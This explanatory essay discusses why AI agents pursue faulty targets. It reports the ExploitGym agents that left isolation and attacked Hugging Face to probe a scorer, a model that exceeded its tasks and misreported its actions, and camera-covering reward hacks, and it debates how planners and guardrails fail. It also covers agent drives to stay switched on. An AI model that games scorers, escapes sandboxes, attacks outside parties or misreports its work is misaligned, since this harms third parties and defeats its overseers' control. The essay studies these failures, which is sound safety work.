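In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

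The test pushed agents towards cheating. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken through the specified weakness, and the instructions said that any other method would fail. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had one of these impossible tasks.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for the method they had used. It didn't, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers alone. Instead, they spent days trying to fake the evidence or find out how the scorer worked, and that search led them to Hugging Face.

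In the terms used for the cleaning robots, the agents had both a wrong target and a wrong dynamics model. They pursued a passing score instead of a solution by the permitted method, and they were mistaken about what would earn that score. Correcting their belief about the scorer might well have prevented the attack, but they would probably still have cheated.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. These counts are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classification, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

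Some agents compared consequences much as a planner does. One had prepared a risky trick but dropped it after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin the agent's own task in more than 20%. Others had no clear account of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

Not every agent tried to maximise its own score. Several ran experiments that would probably end their own task, because the results would help the others. According to one researcher, the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain this behaviour, but the investigation didn't cover it.

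Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, so misunderstood instructions are a poor explanation for the attack. One of them decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical objections rarely changed what agents did, although one agent refused to join and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the issues to understand. The set-up clearly contributed, but agents that knew the rules still chose to break them. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so their findings can't show whether training taught the agents to pass tests by any available means.

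### GPT-6.1 Astra and other disclosures

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

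One would expect this pattern from a training target that rewards finished work and gives too little weight to permission and honest reporting. Similarly, the planner that scored only cleaning put less effort into being careful around the furniture. But the public evidence doesn't establish that the training target was the cause. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the original news report didn't say which ones. OpenAI still had to investigate why the model had become worse.

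*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework on 17 September, before the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, citing at least 80 cyber incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and attributes the Hugging Face attack to an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction between agents. The number of incidents is a reason for concern about containment, but it is little evidence of what the agents were pursuing.

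### Whether step-by-step reasoning is lookahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning. They model a reasoning agent as a *step-wise greedy policy*, which takes the action with the best immediate score and never simulates what follows. They prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly, because if it prefers action a to action b, there is an environment where a leads to no reward and b leads to an arbitrarily large one. Keeping several partial plans doesn't solve the problem, because enough higher-scoring first steps can still displace the good one.

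In experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered questions by following links through a network of facts. As the required route grew longer, greedy choice and beam search lost accuracy quickly, and lookahead more slowly. When researchers forced the correct first step, all three methods did equally well, so most of the difference came from early mistakes.

An agent that really worked this way would be fairly safe from exploits like covering the camera. The first step toward covering it earns nothing, so a greedy robot would keep cleaning. But the proofs allow the immediate score to be unrelated to long-run value. If the score already reflects what an action leads to, taking the highest-scoring action is good planning, as it was for the chess network that plays without search. Training on delayed rewards pushes a model's preferences toward long-run value. Wang and colleagues accept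 that reinforcement learning does some planning in advance and stores it in the model's parameters, but they object that the agent can't revise its early commitments while it runs.

The Hugging Face agents worked for days on projects that could succeed only once a scorer passed them. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a preference for immediate results, although it doesn't show that each agent simulated the whole sequence in advance.

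Wang and colleagues propose adding explicit tree search to language-model agents, which improved performance in their tests. Those tests used a sound evaluation signal. With a faulty one, tree search could give a short-sighted agent the lookahead it needs to find an exploit.

### Incoherent failures

A different doubt is that agents may fail too erratically to be pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and split their error into two parts:

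$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Failures became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, the longer half of a model's answers was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

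They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

But when the researchers gave the language models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. The budget is closer to search strength than the length of a model's reasoning is, because the designer sets the budget, while the length may depend on how confused the model already is.

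The measure also counts a rare exploit as incoherence. Suppose the camera robot should earn 20, but covers its camera and earns 0 with probability p. The mean squared error is 400p and the variance is 400p(1 − p), so

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{400\,p(1-p)}{400\,p}=1-p$$

A robot that skilfully covers its camera in one run in a hundred is therefore 99% incoherent. If a planner simulates 100 such runs and carries out the one with the highest target score, it covers the camera 63% of the time, and incoherence drops to 37%. Search can thus turn an occasional failure into a consistent one. Only a small share of the agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack, so an analyst comparing all runs could attribute much of the attack to variance, even though the participants cooperated for days.

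Hägele and colleagues believe that the targets in their tasks had no meaningful flaw. They worry that a flaw in a training objective would eventually cause most of the error, as more capable models eliminate the other kinds. Their results are good evidence that long tasks produce erratic failures when the objective is sound, but the study did not test faulty objectives.

### Telling a wrong target from an error

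A single bad run usually has several possible explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by repeating the task and changing one condition at a time.

| Change | If the agent pursues a wrong target | If the agent is making an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow more computation | The target score rises and the true result falls | Both fall, or results scatter more |
| Correct a false belief | It finds another way to the same end | It returns to permitted behaviour |
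| Change what the scorer rewards | Its behaviour follows the scorer | Its mistakes stay much the same |
| Block the exploit | It looks for a new exploit | It goes back to the task |

Another control would let the agent report that a task is impossible. If the agent then stops cheating, it probably cheated largely because it had no permitted alternative. If it still cheats because a pass scores higher than an honest report, the test's design does less to excuse the cheating.

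The Hugging Face case came close to the third test by accident. Once the agents believed the scorer would check their method, they stopped relying on the answers they had and worked on faking the method. Their behaviour changed with the score they expected, which fits a wrong target better than random error. But nobody varied that belief in a controlled way, and many agents learned it from one another, so their choices weren't independent.

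Behaviour alone also can't show where a target came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Saved versions of a model from different stages of training would show when the cheating began. Retraining the model without the suspected rewards would give stronger evidence of the cause. The MONA experiments made a similar comparison between two ways of training on the same task.

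Outside researchers may soon be able to do some of this work. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has started a pilot programme to give METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, intermediate versions, training data and source code. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or to protect its intellectual property.

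## Whether to build agents around a search target

Investigators had to infer what the agents in these incidents were pursuing, because a language model has no separate score that anyone can read. Some researchers would therefore build agents around an explicit search target that engineers can inspect. Others think an agent built to maximise a score will eventually exploit mistakes in the score.

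### LeCun's costs and guardrails

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent with two modes, which VentureBeat traces to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In Mode 1, the agent reacts directly to what it perceives, like a default policy. Mode 2 is an explicit planner. It uses a *world model*, LeCun's term for a dynamics model, to predict the results of candidate action sequences and searches for the one with the lowest total cost. The agent can then train Mode 1 to imitate Mode 2's choices, but Mode 1 would also learn the planner's mistakes.

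The cost has a fixed part, the *intrinsic cost*, and a learned part, the *critic*. Designers build in the intrinsic cost, which rates each predicted state much as pain or hunger would. The critic is trained to estimate the intrinsic cost still to come, so its estimate serves as the leaf value.

LeCun also wants guardrails. In a 2026 interview, described in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, he said that the agent should rule out every plan with a predicted safety violation and then pick the remaining plan that comes closest to its goal. With C for the cost, $g_i$ for the guardrails and hats for predictions, it solves

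$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} C(\hat s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\hat s_t)\le 0\ \text{ for every } i$$

LeCun argues that the design of such an agent makes it unable to violate its guardrails, whereas training a language model on human feedback only makes bad behaviour less likely. He grants that the cost functions may be wrong and that the world model may predict badly, but he thinks engineers can test for these faults and fix them.

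The Hugging Face attack gives this some support. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was out of scope but carried on, while a planner with a working guardrail would have dropped any plan it recognised as out of scope. Someone would still have to turn "out of scope" into a test on predicted states. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun says the recent incidents happened because the sandboxes leaked and the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". His point about the sandboxes fits the investigations better than his point about the agents, given what the agents wrote about scope.

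The guarantee covers only the violations that designers wrote down. Suppose the camera robot has a guardrail against covering its lens, but it can take 4 steps to turn the camera to a blank wall, after which it again scores 2 per step on the faulty target. That plan scores 2(H − 4), so the guardrail only raises the depth at which the override begins from 7 to 9.

The guarantee also applies only to predicted states, not real ones. A guardrail that relied on the faulty simulators in Khattar and colleagues' tests would have allowed every unsafe action those simulators predicted to be safe.

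LeCun's claim about debugging holds up better. Bakshi and Bose could compare their planner's learned score with the true return, find where the robot lost points and repair the drawer task with new labels. Nobody can yet do that with a target hidden inside a trained network. But Bakshi and Bose had the true return to compare with, and before they ran the planner, the worst reward model had looked like the best.

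### Byrnes's objection

LeCun's 2022 paper lists drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and briefly mentions costs that would make the agent kind. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of planning agents with learned models, replied that LeCun had left out the hard part, which is how to write those costs. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to do this.

Byrnes had to guess how LeCun meant to do it. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate how happy and well treated the humans in it look. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The network might then give an extremely good score to a scene of people strapped into beds, thanking the robot for keeping their heroin drips running. Byrnes doesn't claim the agent would necessarily seek out this scene, but he guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely and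 sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

The design can go wrong in unfamiliar situations because the frozen network may evaluate them incorrectly or the critic may mispredict the frozen network's output. If either error makes a plan look better than it is, the planner will tend to favor that plan. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent discovers that it enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and finds that certain textures score far higher than anything real.

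LeCun's architecture could make such errors easier for the agent to find. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its actions would change the cost. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to make images that fool a classifier.

A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost reads the world model's internal variables rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that those variables change as the agent learns, so it is unclear how a frozen cost could keep reading them correctly.

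Byrnes also worries that the listed drives work against human control. An agent that wants to avoid hunger or satisfy its curiosity has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Removing those drives wouldn't be enough, because a goal like designing a better solar cell gives the agent the same reason. LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Byrnes's point is compatible with that, because it requires only a goal and a planner that looks far enough ahead.

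The robot experiments support the first part of the objection. A frozen reward model trained on human labels led a planner to pull at the air 10 cm short of a drawer handle. The experiments can't test the second part, because a simulated arm has no resources to gather. They also suggest that some of these faults are easier to patch than Byrnes expects, at least where a person can watch the result and say what was wrong.

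Byrnes doesn't consider the design hopeless. He guesses that the corresponding part of the human brain would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, though nobody knows what they are. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to him, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections.

### Turner's case against maximising evaluations

Alexander Turner, co-author of the theorem about keeping options open, thinks the search for a better evaluator is a mistake. He objects to building an agent that considers every possible plan and takes the one its evaluator rates highest. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a single badly overrated one can get the highest rating. Even a panel of people with thousands of years to study each plan might read one that impaired their judgement and made them give it an enormous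 score. Choosing the highest-rated of all plans therefore amounts to searching for inputs that fool the evaluator. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner.

He illustrates the difference with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike when young. As the first child gets cleverer, he discovers ways to raise her rating that have nothing to do with work, which the second child has no reason to look for.

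Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun wants a fun afternoon rather than a high rating. In his account, values are large collections of learned habits, each active in certain situations, that influence which plans come to mind and which ones the agent develops. Someone who likes sweets would still like them after losing the habit of salivating at the word "candy". No single habit has to be right in every situation, so the agent doesn't need a perfectly robust evaluator. An agent that can predict the results of its own thinking also won't search for plans it would overrate, because it will expect that search to turn out badly. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* restates his conclusion that robust grading is unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural.

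The drawer experiment supports the warning but complicates the remedy. The planner considered only 256 proposals, rather than 10²⁰, and sampled them from around a cloned policy, yet hard search with human labels failed in all 20 runs. Sampling near the cloned policy therefore gave no protection once a faulty evaluator chose among the plans. Turner could fairly answer that this planner maximised evaluations, which is the design he rejects.

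His own sketch of an alternative starts with an empty plan, samples five possible changes, accepts the first that increases the predicted number of diamonds (his example goal), and repeats. Suppose a camera robot with the faulty target plans this way, and "cover the lens" is one in a thousand of the sampled changes. It has a 10% chance of coming up within 20 rounds and a 99% chance within 1,000. Once it comes up, the robot accepts it because it raises the score from 20 to 34. The cross-entropy method, which also improves plans step by step, did worst on the plate task with the learned reward.

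If the robot instead judges plans by how clean it expects the floor to be, it will reject covering the lens. Turner's proposal therefore depends on training an agent to care about roughly the right thing. To train an agent to care about diamonds, he suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects them. The agent that ran past its coin shows how this can fail, since it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward without anyone fooling an evaluator. Turner accepts that an agent with bad values would be dangerous. He claims only that slightly imperfect values are much safer than a slightly imperfect evaluator under maximal search. No experiment has yet compared the two in agents that can reflect on their own planning.

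### Replies to Turner

One reply to Turner is that real agents do search for actions that their value functions rate highly. MuZero, for example, does this with tree search, and the search finds overrated actions whether or not anyone describes it as trying to. Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first searches are a clear example. Turner's defenders answer that the planner is only a tool, and that an agent with decent values would choose not to use it in a way that defeats those values.

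The two sides also disagree about what training does to the part of an agent that proposes exploits. One commenter argued that when an exploit fools the value network and people later mark the outcome as bad, the correction goes to the value network, while the part that proposed the exploit keeps its earlier reinforcement. If that part finds a new exploit every hundred training steps, it might survive indefinitely. Another commenter replied that the parts that do legitimate work get reinforced all the time, so the part that proposes exploits would steadily lose influence. Researchers could test this by measuring how often an agent proposes exploits after each correction.

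Wei Dai raised the concern that a developer whose agent doesn't search as hard as it can may lose to a competitor whose agent does. Turner thinks searching that hard is a disadvantage, because a planner that considers every plan wastes effort generating deceptive ones and then defending itself against them.

The experiments support hard search in some conditions but not others. In HalfCheetah, hard search on the true reward performed far better than the cloned policy, so a developer who left it out would have fallen behind. Hard search on the learned reward brought no gain. In Diplomacy, search weakly pulled towards human play did at least as well as search without that pull. Competition would therefore favour hard search most where the target is sound. But an agent with a faulty target can still earn its owner customers or money while harming other people, and then a developer competing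 with others has no incentive to stop using it.

Wei Dai also doubted that human minds are as safe a model as Turner suggests, because people consider few plans and still talk themselves into destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and would then encounter dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner replied that many such ideas spread because other people had shaped them to be persuasive, though he conceded that the risk exists and that its size matters.

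Another commenter thought the argument rested on an unrealistic planner, since practical ones spread their choices with a softmax instead of always taking the top plan. Wei Dai answered that a softmax also almost always picks the top plan when it scores far above the rest. For example, at depth 20 and temperature 1, the camera robot covers the lens with probability 0.999 even if its default policy would do so only once in a thousand runs.

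### Limiting the planner's depth

Some people would keep the planner but restrict it. One forum commenter recommends doing as much planning as possible in an explicit search tree, where people can inspect the predicted states, and then reducing the tree's depth. The commenter claims that an agent unable to plan more than a dozen steps ahead can't plan to behave well in training so that it can do something else later.

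A depth limit is simple to set and verify, and it reduces the errors that build up in a learned dynamics model. In the MONA grid world, longer training horizons made blocking the camera more common. This is reasonable evidence that short horizons prevent exploits that need several unrewarded steps.

Limiting search depth rules out good plans along with bad ones. A brush that really doubled the cleaning speed after 3 steps of fitting would have the same scores as covering the lens, so a robot limited to depth 5 would reject both. An overseer's approval can restore some of the good plans, but only the ones the overseer understands.

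Shallow search can also fail in several ways. If the leaf value comes from the faulty target, the robot covers its lens at depth 3. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the leaf value short-sighted too, and would lose much of what makes shallow search strong. A policy trained on long episodes can look ahead without a search tree. Some exploits need no lookahead. Bakshi and Bose's arm did worse on the drawer even when a learned reward was used only to choose among noisy versions of its next action.

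The effect of a depth limit also depends on how many actions each step covers. LeCun wants agents to plan at several levels of abstraction, where one high-level step stands for many actions. If the camera robot plans in blocks of three actions, covering the lens takes one block, and at a depth of only three blocks it scores 12, while cleaning scores 9. With three levels of planning, where each step above the lowest level stands for 12 steps of the level below, a 12-step limit allows plans of 1,728 actions.

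### Searching for limited subgoals

A planner can also work towards one narrow goal at a time, without having to evaluate a person's whole life. Turner imagines planning serving a person's values in this way. In his example, a pupil who wants to concentrate in class notices that talk about a video game will distract him, so he sets himself the subgoal of leaving the conversation and finds an excuse.

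A planner that maximises its chance of success still has an incentive to exploit, even if its goal is narrow. Armstrong's robot blocked a camera to gain less than a hundredth of a reward. It helps more if the agent takes the first proposal from its default policy that passes a test for the subgoal. The formula from Stroebl and colleagues then applies, where c is the share of proposals that achieve the subgoal and f is the share of failures that pass the test. If c is 50% and f is 1%, the accepted plan achieves the subgoal 99% of the time, however many proposals the agent draws.

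This approach limits capability when the subgoal is hard. If only one proposal in a thousand achieves it, a plan that passes the same test is sound just 9% of the time. The agent is therefore reliable mainly at things its default policy already does fairly often. Side effects also remain, because a test for "the robot has crossed the room" doesn't check whether the vase is intact. Someone or something must also choose the subgoals, and if a second planner chooses them to maximise a faulty target, the original problem recurs in that planner.

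### Gathering labels where the planner goes

Designers can instead let the planner search, label what it does and retrain the target. This option restricts the planner least and has the best direct evidence of the three. On the drawer task, it helped Bakshi and Bose's planner more than any change to the weights. With the cautious score added, hard search beat the cloned policy.

The main drawback of building agents this way is the time and labour it takes. The planner may find a different fault after each round of training, so designers can't know in advance how many rounds they need. For the same reason, they have to keep the planner's strength fixed or start again when they raise it. They may also have to hold the agent back from new situations until people have labelled some of what it does there.

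The method can't correct flaws that the labellers don't see. The two researchers called about 70% of the planner's calibration pairs ties, and those close pairs were the ones that mattered. A plan that deceives the labeller gets a good label, which trains the target to score it highly, so Turner's objection still applies to a planner capable of deceiving people. Labels also don't help with an accident that is irreversible the first time it happens. In a simulator, the designer can safely observe the failure first, provided that the simulator reproduces it.

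### Disagreements about what people will build

Some of these disputes are about facts, and experiments could settle at least part of each. LeCun and Byrnes disagree about whether engineers can write and repair cost functions well enough for a capable planner. Turner and his critics disagree about whether an agent can be highly capable without searching hard for plans it rates highly, and whether reflection would lead it to avoid plans that it rates highly by mistake.

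Other disagreements are about which agents people will choose to build. One of Turner's critics said avoiding planners would be fine if planning turned out not to be useful or developers agreed to give it up, but that otherwise someone has to make planners safe. For that reason, a person could accept everything Turner says about evaluators and still work on improving them.

At least one well-funded company intends to build planners. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised \$1.03 billion. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), its systems are meant to predict what happens next and use those predictions to choose the best actions. Early results are small but promising. 鉅亨網 reports that LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter model published in March 2026, succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such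 as Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Success on such tasks is easy to define, so the result is evidence about planning, but not about how to write a search target that accounts for kindness or permission.

LeCun expects the need for a new approach to be obvious to everyone by early 2027, but he doesn't expect the solutions to exist by then. Developers of language-model agents may add explicit search without waiting for his design, and Wang, Wu and colleagues already propose doing so. Those agents would combine a planner with a default policy whose goals nobody can read.
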